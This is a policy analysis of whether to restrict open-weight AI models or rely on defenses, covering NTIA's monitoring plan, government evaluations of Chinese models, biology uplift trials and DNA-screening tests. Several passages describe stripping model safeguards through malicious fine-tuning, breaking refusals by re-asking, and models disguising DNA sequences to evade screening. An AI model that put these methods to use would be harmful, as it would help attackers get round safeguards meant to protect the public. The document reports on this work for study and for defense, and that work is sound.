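The possible restrictions ranged from an outright ban to staged release or government approval of a model's license terms, and NTIA acknowledged that targeted restrictions might have smaller drawbacks than broad ones. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have found for open-source software. If judges agreed, they could strike down a restriction even if the evidence of danger was strong, which is a practical reason to have defenses ready.

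NTIA warned that under either alternative to restriction, monitoring open weights or promoting them, the government might have to spend more on countering the resulting harms, for example on cyber defense.

### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA chose monitoring, in which the government would first collect evidence by funding research and by encouraging audits or, where it had the authority, requiring them. It would audit closed models too, since open-weight models will probably be able to do later what the most capable closed models can do now. For each risk, officials would keep a file listing warning signs, a threshold for each sign, and possible responses. The signs could be technical, such as an AI agent's skill at operating other software, or social, such as how easily people can buy a dangerous material.

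Officials would then compare the signs with the thresholds. They would also track the capability lag, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway". Toner's adaptation buffer covers much the same period, but she wants people to use it to build defenses, while NTIA wanted officials to use it to decide what to do.

If a risk crossed its threshold, meaning that the marginal risks of open weights "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits, NTIA asked officials only to consider intervening. It wanted significant evidence before they restricted access to models, because restrictions would burden everyone who builds on open weights. It did not set a threshold for any actual risk or settle which laws would permit a restriction.

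NTIA also argued for waiting on the grounds that an immediate ban on releases would cut off evidence the government needed. This is a fair point about research on safeguards or misuse, much of which requires access to weights. But NTIA conceded that studies of existing models reveal relatively little about future ones. Publishing a model is a good way to find out how dangerous it is, but doing so can cause serious harm if the model turns out to be dangerous.

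### Whether NTIA endorsed defense as a substitute

Some passages support the common reading. NTIA wrote that the most effective way to reduce risk will in many cases lie "downstream of the model weights", meaning at a later step between the model and the harm. It asked officials to consider, for each risk, whether to intervene there instead. Its examples included restricting dangerous physical materials, improving filters for phishing emails, strengthening content moderation, and making vulnerable systems "more robust and resilient". It suggested such measures particularly for cases where restricting weights would be unjustified or illegal.

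NTIA listed these defenses as one kind of response under the last of its three steps, alongside restrictions on models, and the government could choose either or both. It did not assess how well the defenses worked or argue that they were good enough to make restrictions unnecessary.

An appendix contains a worked example that doesn't fit the common reading well. In this hypothetical, AI is making some weapon easier to build, and the two warning signs are how much expertise the builder still needs and how hard the materials are to get. The table shows which responses the government would consider in each case. "Models" means restricting open weights and access to certain kinds of closed models, "materials" means restricting the ingredients, and "fine-tuning" means controlling how customers customize closed models.

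| Source of materials | Average adult could build it | Hobbyist or graduate in the field | Master's degree in the field | Doctorate in the field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local store or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialty supplier, no legal limits | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
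| Specialty supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Nothing |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

In the bottom row, the government already regulates the materials heavily. That defense is enough as long as the builder needs a master's degree or a doctorate. Once a hobbyist can do it, restricting models is the only response left. So in this example defense can replace restriction only up to a certain level of capability, which is the weak form of the argument for defense. NTIA stressed that the template illustrates how to make decisions and does not recommend particular thresholds, but the example shows that the agency considered it possible for defenses to become insufficient.

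NTIA advised against restrictions only "at this time". Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, a short online summary, repeats that phrase and keeps the option of restricting some classes of weights later. Both documents therefore offer little support for the strong form.

### The danger of late evidence

NTIA acknowledged a weakness in its plan. Researchers mostly study models that are already available, so evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after the dangerous models, closed or open, had been released.

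When evidence of a risk comes from a closed model, the government has time to act before open-weight models catch up. Open-weight models cannot be recalled after release, which is why NTIA put so much emphasis on auditing closed ones. In 2024 it expected open-weight models to match closed models "within months or years". The difference between months and years matters greatly to a government that has to run tests, consult lawyers and perhaps pass a law.

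NTIA's approach also depended on monitoring, but NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity at the time to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. It made building that capacity a large part of its recommendation. Until that happened, the policy in practice was to leave weights unrestricted, even though the government might not notice problems in time.

### From monitoring plan to model testing

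Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. NTIA's plan was advisory, so later officials could choose whether to carry it out.

NTIA had counted on the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to examine leading models before and after release, and some of this testing does take place. The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and it now publishes assessments of Chinese open-weight models. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model.

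CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how the testing works. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran the model on its own servers, and gave it tasks in software, science, mathematics and hacking. It then combined the scores on a single scale, using a statistical method that accounts for task difficulty, and looked for American models at the same level. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar in overall ability to a closed model from December 2025 and in hacking ability to one from February 2026. These comparisons directly measure NTIA's runway, which was about six months in general and four in cybersecurity.

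CAISI also examined GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when CAISI set it to work building exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI scored the biology answers on whether the model responded and in how much detail, but didn't check whether they were correct, so the test cannot show whether the model would help anyone make a weapon. CAISI did not test copies with the built-in safeguards removed, and it described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

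The assessment is dated three weeks after the weights came out. The next one came earlier in the release process. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 through its own service on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint report by the British and American institutes, found that Kimi K3 was well below the best closed models at hacking but better than GLM-5.2. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a small corporate network with no active defenders, and its safeguards did not prevent it from trying.

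NTIA had asked for this kind of evidence, and it was available four days before the planned release. But neither the assessment nor the report on GLM-5.2 sets a threshold for an unacceptable result or proposes a response to one. The American government would also have had few choices after a bad result, since it has no authority over what a company in Beijing publishes.

CAISI assessed the next GLM model, GLM-5.3, in September and found it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own tests, done for Anthropic, suggest that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help. Anthropic had first announced this ability five months earlier in a closed model, Claude Mythos Preview. Because Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, it matters that a government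 laboratory agrees.

Other estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity are similar. AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a broader index from the research group Epoch AI and placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. NTIA's review took nine months from order to publication and ended with a recommendation to collect more evidence. A government that took that long to respond to a dangerous capability in a closed model would probably finish after an open-weight model with the same capability had been released.

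### The 2026 dispute over Chinese models

NTIA had mainly considered whether American developers should publish weights. By 2026 the leading open-weight models were Chinese, and the argument in Washington had moved to whether Americans should use them.

The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* reports that the Commerce Department drafted rules against Chinese open models in supply chains as early as summer 2025. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the department also considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a license. The White House considered an order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

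These plans stalled over their likely effect on the market, and Kimi K3 revived them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, spent weeks debating how far to go, according to The Decoder, which cites New York Times reporting. Options included sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. The administration backed off for the moment after Silicon Valley objected. Tom's Hardware reports that critics such as David Sacks and the former White House adviser Sriram Krishnan had argued that a ban would harm innovation and hand the market to the leading American laboratories.

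The measures the administration did adopt were voluntary. An executive order in June created a review process for AI models, which launched on July 2 and includes scanning open-source software. Semafor reported that a senior official did not rule out further action on Chinese open models. A framework followed in August. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a description of it as a "pre-release cooperation mechanism", with limits on the use of Chinese models still being negotiated separately. In September, a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

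The most detailed proposals came on November 20 from two House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China. They had begun investigating in April and looked closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to the press release announcing the results, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they also asked whether American strategy leaves companies to choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones.

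The chairmen compare Chinese models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee report argues that AI models would be harder to remove, because companies can modify and rename them and build them into other products without disclosing where they came from. The comparison is reasonable for dependence on a supplier but weaker for sabotage or sudden withdrawal, because a company can keep running a model it has downloaded, whatever Beijing decides about later models.

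According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, an inventory of the AI components inside products, systematic testing of Chinese models, and a ban on those models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. One group of recommendations concerns sharing threat information and strengthening defenses.

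Most of these measures would make American organizations less dependent on Chinese suppliers but would do much less about misuse, which the chairmen give as a reason for alarm. They point out that anyone can strip GLM-5.3's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, and they cite attacks on South Korean banks in which the intruder reportedly used a DeepSeek model. No American procurement rule would have stopped that intruder. An order against hosting could have more effect because, as MacCarthy argues, it might make large models harder to download and run. However, the attacker could still use a host abroad.

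The proposed limits also depend on where a model was made. NTIA wanted the government to base its actions on what models can do. By that standard, an American open-weight model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 would deserve the same scrutiny, but under the chairmen's plan the government would help build it. The United States is moving toward NTIA's third option, promoting openness, for its own models while debating limits on access to Chinese ones, and neither policy depends on whether American defenses are ready.

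### Promised defenses and who pays

Kapoor and Narayanan describe resilience as protection spread over many places, which also spreads the cost and may explain why governments tend to underfund it. A restriction needs one rule that binds a handful of developers, whereas resilience needs thousands of hospitals, utilities, software companies and DNA manufacturers to spend money. Most of them are outside any one agency's control, and each can hope that the others will do enough. Officials also get little credit for preventing an attack.

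NTIA suggested subsidies for open models and grants for research. It mentioned filters, hardened systems and help for victims only as possibilities and assigned nobody to pay for them. The July 2026 industry letter also names no one to pay for them.

This matters because the case against restriction often relies on defenses that do not exist yet. In the earlier example, a model would cause 100 units of harm a year. Defenses would prevent 80% of that harm, and a restriction would prevent half of whatever remained but also eliminate legitimate use worth 20 units.

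| | Total loss without the restriction | Total loss with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody funds the defenses | 20 | 30 |
| Nobody funds them | 100 | 70 |

If the money arrives, declining the restriction was right and saves 10. If it does not, declining it was wrong and costs 30. Declining therefore makes sense only if the chance of funding is above 75%. (The cost of the defenses themselves is the same with or without the restriction, so it does not affect the comparison.)

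This assumes that the restriction does not change the chance of funding. The restriction might lower that chance if officials believed they had solved the problem, or raise it if the delay gave legislatures time to pass a budget. Opponents would have a good argument if they could show that restrictions greatly reduce the chance of funding.

The result also depends on the restriction working. Suppose it stops only 5% of the harm because equally good models are available from China. It then prevents 5 units of harm without funded defenses and fewer with them, still at a cost of 20, so it is not worth having in either case. This may be close to the American position in late 2026 for a rule that binds only American developers. The availability of Chinese models is a good reason to reject such a rule, but it makes neglecting defense worse, because almost all of the 100 units of harm remain and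 nothing else is in place to reduce them.

If governments neglect resilience and then resort to harsher measures, as Kapoor and Narayanan predict, those measures will come too late for models already published. One way to avoid this would be for NTIA to track the state of defenses as a warning sign, for instance the share of DNA orders that manufacturers screen or the time hospitals take to install urgent patches. The government could then delay a model's release while screening was patchy, even if it would allow the same release with nearly universal screening. For a foreign model that Washington cannot delay, the same warning sign could trigger emergency spending, provided Congress had approved the money beforehand.

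## Controlled tests of misuse and of defenses

The case for defense relies on the claims that a released model adds little to what attackers can already do and that defenders can handle whatever it does add. Experiments can test both claims, but researchers have tested the first far more often.

### Novices in the laboratory

The largest trial of AI and hands-on biology took place in Massachusetts in summer 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, both groups worked on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus is not known to cause disease. Participants had an equipped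 laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The people who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 was also available for the last two weeks. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions, so participants had access closer to that of an open-weight model user than to that of an ordinary customer.

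Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The difference is far from statistically significant, but with only nine successes the trial could not reliably detect a moderate effect. The results are compatible with AI having any effect from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and the forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also overestimated how many people would succeed.

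The partial results slightly favor AI. In the AI group, 69% of participants successfully grew cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, which followed a plan they had registered in advance.

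The trial is good evidence against the idea that the models of mid-2025 could turn most novices into competent virologists within two months. It provides less evidence about the whole process of making a weapon, because the researchers supplied the materials and the laboratory. An attacker would have to obtain both, and many of the defenses that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend apply at that stage.

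### Why expert-level answers did not produce expert-level work

One of the trial's organizers, writing for the AI evaluator METR (2026), notes that o3 had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The trial's participants had access to o3 for eight weeks but still mostly failed.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or how to recognize a wrong answer. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and people who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by watching and practicing, and a video may convey it better than text. If a lack of tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, better chatbots will not remove it quickly.

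A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), points to a different obstacle, based on the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer before assembling them by hand. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with the right choice. Only 12 of them finished the task, a 21% success rate for the manual work. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, and a few had used an unsuitable method. Only 29 could have succeeded, so the success rate for the manual work may have been as high as 41%.

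The models had often given bad advice at this step. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. Good advice might not have led everyone the models misled to succeed, since those who chose correctly may also have been more careful in their lab work. Still, the reassuring result came partly from errors that developers have since fixed, so it would be unwise to apply it to current models.

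Effects are much larger in trials done entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so people could gain more as they learn to use AI well.

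AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a test in which non-experts wrote instructions for recovering a virus, a task halfway between answering questions and doing laboratory work. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI also says that novices have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This conflicts with what Hong and colleagues found, and it is hard to say why because AISI has published its laboratory results only in outline.

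These trials suggest that AI has removed much of the difficulty of planning misuse but considerably less of the difficulty of carrying it out. Defenses that make the physical work harder are therefore a sensible investment. But this gap applies to the models of 2025, and nothing in the results suggests that it is permanent.

### Trials with newer models

Few trials have used stronger models, and those that exist are small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (July 2026) compares the experiments since 2023. Apart from the trial by Hong and colleagues, its table of studies includes only laboratory experiments with ten people or fewer. In a planning exercise that Anthropic ran for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone, although none of their plans was fully viable. Most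 trials instead study novices, who need more help than experts to become dangerous but are far more numerous.

The newest trial comes from Reflection AI, an open-weight developer that was deciding whether to publish its new model, Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 20 people without scientific training who had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. A specialist scored the plans, none of which was carried out. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

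Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial cannot establish this because no group worked with the internet alone. Comparing two open-weight models can show whether Beam is more dangerous than what people can already download, but not how much help both models give. This is the moving baseline problem again, built into the experiment's design. The averages also understate the importance of the person who scored 56, because a catastrophe needs only one success. A group in which nine people make no progress and one makes a lot is more worrying than a group of ten who all make a little. With so few participants, though, the person who scored 56 might simply have been unusually able.

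Open-weight models can now outscore experts on virology questions. Reflection AI tested 13 of them on 107 questions on which experts scored 21.1%. GLM-5.2 scored highest, with 56.4%, while Beam scored 52% and Kimi K3 50.5%. In a separate test of high-risk biology requests that a model should decline, Beam refused 65%, and ten of the other models refused at most 36%.

Scores like these are becoming less useful as warnings. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many biology test questions no longer provide useful information about newer models' abilities. Recent progress is concentrated in the hardest tasks, which specialists consider most relevant to real danger. When every model beats the experts, a higher score gives a government little evidence about whether a novice could finish the work, which only another laboratory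 trial can settle.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

An attacker who has a model's weights can also retrain the model, which nobody did in the trials above. OpenAI examined this danger before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing who could not build such a model from scratch.

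Researchers first rewarded an OpenAI model for complying with dangerous requests until it refused almost none of them, and it kept its general ability. They then trained it further to solve biology problems using a web browser and to solve practice hacking problems. On one set of biology questions, the version that OpenAI planned to publish scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored higher than the human experts. A developer who tests only the published version can therefore miss most of the danger.

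Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and about equally well on average in tests with the nonprofit SecureBio. It was also weaker than o3 at hacking, and neither model could complete a simulated network attack without hints. At the time, OpenAI rated o3 below "High", the level at which it considers a model able to give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its safety advisory group placed the retrained gpt-oss below that level too. On most biology tests, some other open-weight model already did about as well, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk.

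"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" retrains gpt-oss for misuse before testing it, which is much better than testing a model with its safeguards on, but its comparison with rival open-weight models is uneven. The researchers did not retrain the rivals, so those may be more dangerous than they appeared, which would make gpt-oss's added risk smaller. On the other hand, the researchers had limited training data and tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. They call their results noisy for these reasons. They also measured only what the model could do and did not test whether any defense would stop an attacker using it.

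The study gives little support to the strong form of the argument for defense. Wallace and colleagues share the concern that small increases in risk add up, and they expect that even small open-weight models may one day cross OpenAI's "High" threshold. To keep releases safe, they call for models that resist harmful retraining and for broader investment in resilience to biological attacks, cyberattacks and other threats. On this view, future releases require better defenses than those that exist now.

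### How much protection a closed model offers

Whether publishing a model's weights adds danger also depends on how hard closed models are to misuse. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biology information despite the models' safeguards.

That evidence is from 2025, and the best safeguards have been improving. AISI tested two closed models released six months apart, looking in each for a single trick that would reliably defeat its biology safeguards. Specialists needed ten minutes with the first model and more than seven hours with the second. AISI has eventually broken the safeguards of every system it has tested, but safeguards that take experts seven hours to break would stop many novices. It finds open-weight models much easier to break and reports little progress in protecting them.

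Whenever closed models' safeguards improve, an open-weight model of the same ability becomes riskier by comparison, even though it has not changed. A government that bases release decisions on marginal risk would have to repeat its measurements of both open-weight and closed models.

### The lag in hacking ability

Using two kinds of test, AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking.

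In the first test, models attempted 70 short tasks, such as analyzing an unfamiliar program or breaking a weak cipher. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, while the eight hardest would normally require more than ten years of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty.

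The second kind of test measures whether a model can keep an attack going. AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier, and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the necessary hacking skill or could not sustain a long plan.

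The open-weight models were also much cheaper. The costs per task below cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed model with similar results on short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Time between the two releases | 4 months | 5 months |
| Cost per task, open-weight model | $6.12 | $0.28 |
| Cost per task, closed model | $15.17 | $12.50 |
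| Cost of a long network attack, open-weight model | $46 | $1.19 |
| Cost of a long network attack, closed model | $85 | $85 |

A comparison of ability alone leaves out price. On tasks that both models can do, a criminal with a fixed budget could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for every one with Claude Opus 4.5. This ratio is based on advertised prices, and someone running the weights on rented machines might pay more or less. Defenders can also benefit from the low price, for instance when searching their own code for flaws. But DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far through the simulated network, so the saving does not extend to everything the closed model can do.

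DeepSeek V4-Pro's safeguards only occasionally made it refuse a task, and AISI overcame these refusals by asking again a few times, without retraining the model.

AISI lists several limits. No one defended its test networks, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. It used fewer networks than short tasks, so the seven-month figure is the less reliable of the two. It did not try hard to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The results apply only to hacking, so a government should not assume that the lag in biology is the same.

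AISI also cautioned that the lag it measured could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large improvement that closed models made in April 2026. The September results for GLM-5.3 suggest that they did, and about as quickly as with earlier improvements. This gives defenders reason to assume that any criminal may be able to do in about half a year what the best closed models can do now.

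### Kimi K3 and selective weakness

A model's hacking ability can lag behind its general ability. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models overall, but it was much weaker at attacking software in the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI. Models earned points for each stage of turning 41 recent flaws in a component of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target in about 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

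In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times. A one-in-ten success rate is enough for an attacker who can retry freely, though on a real network the failed attempts might alert the defenders.

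The institutes called their assessment preliminary because the way Moonshot AI hosted Kimi K3 allowed only a selection of tests. They also switched off the American models' protections to measure what those models could do at full ability. The public versions have those protections, so an ordinary attacker would get less out of them than the scores suggest. Kimi K3's safeguards blocked nothing, so the gap in what attackers can use is smaller than the gap in the scores.

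The Decoder suggests that the weakness may come from Kimi K3's training data. An American official had accused Moonshot AI of training the model on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Because Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, any copied outputs would have contained little about hacking. If this is right, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to open-weight ones. But no one has tested this explanation, and it depends on a disputed accusation.

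When Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to carry out attacks before publishing the weights, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports. This lies between restriction and unrestricted release, since everyone gets the model but without its most dangerous skill. Whether it works depends on how cheaply an attacker could train the skill back in, which malicious fine-tuning is well suited to test. OpenAI's experience is mixed. It had roughly halved some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data, and the model was no worse at biology than expected. AISI cites early evidence that removing harmful material can work, but considers it unclear how precisely.

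### Tests of DNA screening

Synthesis screening is the defense with the best experimental evidence. In *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) reported a Microsoft-led test in which they used openly available AI software to redesign 72 dangerous proteins. This produced more than 70,000 variants that had different sequences but might still work. They then tested whether four screening programs would recognize the variants, without making any of the proteins.

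The programs caught the original proteins well but missed many of the redesigned ones, and some programs missed far more than others. The researchers kept this finding private while the programs' makers worked on an update. After the update, the programs caught, on average, about 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to remain dangerous.

This is the clearest example of what advocates of defense have in mind. Freely available AI had created a weakness in a defense, and specialists mostly fixed it within months without restricting the AI. The update also works regardless of who designs the sequence or which model they use.

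About 3% of the most worrying variants still got through. If 20 attackers each had an independent 3% chance of getting an order past the screening, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 46%. Screening therefore cannot be the only protection, although the chance of an attack would be lower than 46% because getting the DNA is only one step toward a weapon. Better software also doesn't help if a supplier does not screen orders or a customer owns a synthesis machine. The researchers predicted by computer which variants would work, so they may have misjudged some.

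In a newer test, Reflection AI asked 13 models, acting as agents, to disguise ten sequences from screening software in a way that someone could later reverse. A panel of other AI models graded each attempt from 0% to 100% on both evasion and the feasibility of reversing the disguise. Kimi K3 had the highest average, 46%, and Beam averaged 28%. Beam never refused, and its average rose to 52% when only the best of its three attempts on each sequence counted. No one ordered any DNA, and the agents faced software on their own machines, so commercial suppliers might well have caught more. But anyone can download these general-purpose models, and they look for weaknesses that the Microsoft-led update may not have been designed to cover. Screening will need testing against each new generation of models and funding to fix the weaknesses found.

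### Trials of societal defenses

Training people to recognize deception is one of the simplest forms of resilience, and Bernardi and colleagues use it as an example. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. Over eight months, they sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a San Diego hospital system and randomly varied the training given to those who fell for a message. Trained employees fell for the messages only 1.7% less often than untrained ones. The trial did not test AI-written messages tailored to each recipient, but training that barely works against ordinary phishing is unlikely to be enough against more convincing messages. Kapoor and colleagues were right to ask whether email filters would stop AI-written scams, since recipients will not reliably catch them.

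Community Notes, the correction system on X that Buterin praises, has a better record. *Community Notes Reduce Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) found that after a note appeared, posts received about 46% fewer reposts and 44% fewer likes than similar posts without notes. The comparison was careful but not randomized. Notes often appear after a false post has done most of its spreading, so they reduce its total reposts and likes by much less. AI could help volunteers write notes sooner, but it could also help propagandists produce more posts than volunteers can check.

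The two results suggest that a defense works better when it changes the system around people than when it relies on each person to be more careful. This is useful when deciding which defenses to fund. Neither study compares its defense with a restriction on AI.

There appear to be no controlled trials of the defenses that matter most in a catastrophe, because no one can randomly assign countries to suffer an engineered pandemic or an attack on the power grid. Researchers can test the components, for example by measuring how well a filter removes particles from a room or how long a hospital takes to restore its records in a drill. Evidence about how the components would perform together, under pressure and against someone trying to defeat them, has to come from exercises and past disasters.

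### What it would take to test substitution directly

Most of the trials above change either the attacker's tools or the defense. To learn whether defense can replace restriction, an experiment would have to vary both. Suppose that volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in for an attack, some with a new open-weight model and some with existing tools, and that each group faces either the old defenses or better ones. The results might look like this, in successes per 100 attempts:

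| | Old defenses | Better defenses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing tools | 10 | 4 |
| New open-weight model | 20 | 8 |

An opponent of restrictions could point out that releasing the model and improving the defenses leaves eight successes, down from the original ten. A supporter could answer that withholding the model would halve the eight to four. Both would be right. The experiment would measure how much a restriction still adds once the defenses are in place, but whether the four additional successes that release allows are tolerable depends on what is at stake and on the restriction's drawbacks.

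Experiments of this kind are feasible for phishing, fraud and intrusions into test networks, where attempts are cheap to run and successes are easy to recognize. They would be far more informative than another comparison of two models' scores.

Testing defenses against catastrophes can require an impractical number of trials. To be 95% confident that a defense fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, researchers would need to observe about 3,000 attempts without a failure. They can run that many sequences through a screening program in an afternoon, but they cannot put 3,000 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks. Even the computer test covers only the kinds of disguise that the testers thought of, and a real attacker will look for others. Experiments can therefore show that a defense is inadequate, as the first screening test did, much more easily than they can show that it is good enough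 to make restriction unnecessary.

Laboratory trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues began theirs in June 2025 and published the results in February 2026, almost eight months later. If open-weight models trail closed ones by about as long in biology as they do in hacking, an open-weight model can match a closed one before a trial of the closed model is finished. To get such evidence before an equivalent open-weight release, a government would have to fund the trial in advance and start it as soon as the closed model appears, or delay the release until the results are in.

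## Cybersecurity in practice

Opponents of restrictions often cite two cases from software security in which powerful tools became available to everyone: the fight over encryption in the 1990s and the free release of automated bug-finding tools. In 2026, AI that can find and exploit software flaws was a harder test of this reasoning.

### Encryption controls and free bug-finding tools

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption software, arguing that criminals would use it to hide from the police. As Kapoor and Narayanan recount in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, officials imposed export controls, proposed backdoors that would let the government read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program.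 Protesters wore T-shirts printed with the source code of an encryption algorithm. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption went on to secure online banking and shopping.

A government that restricts open-weight models is trying to stop the publication of something people can copy at almost no cost, and it burdens honest users who want the models for their own protection. Enforcement would be somewhat easier for the largest models, since they are too large to distribute in print and need expensive hardware to run.

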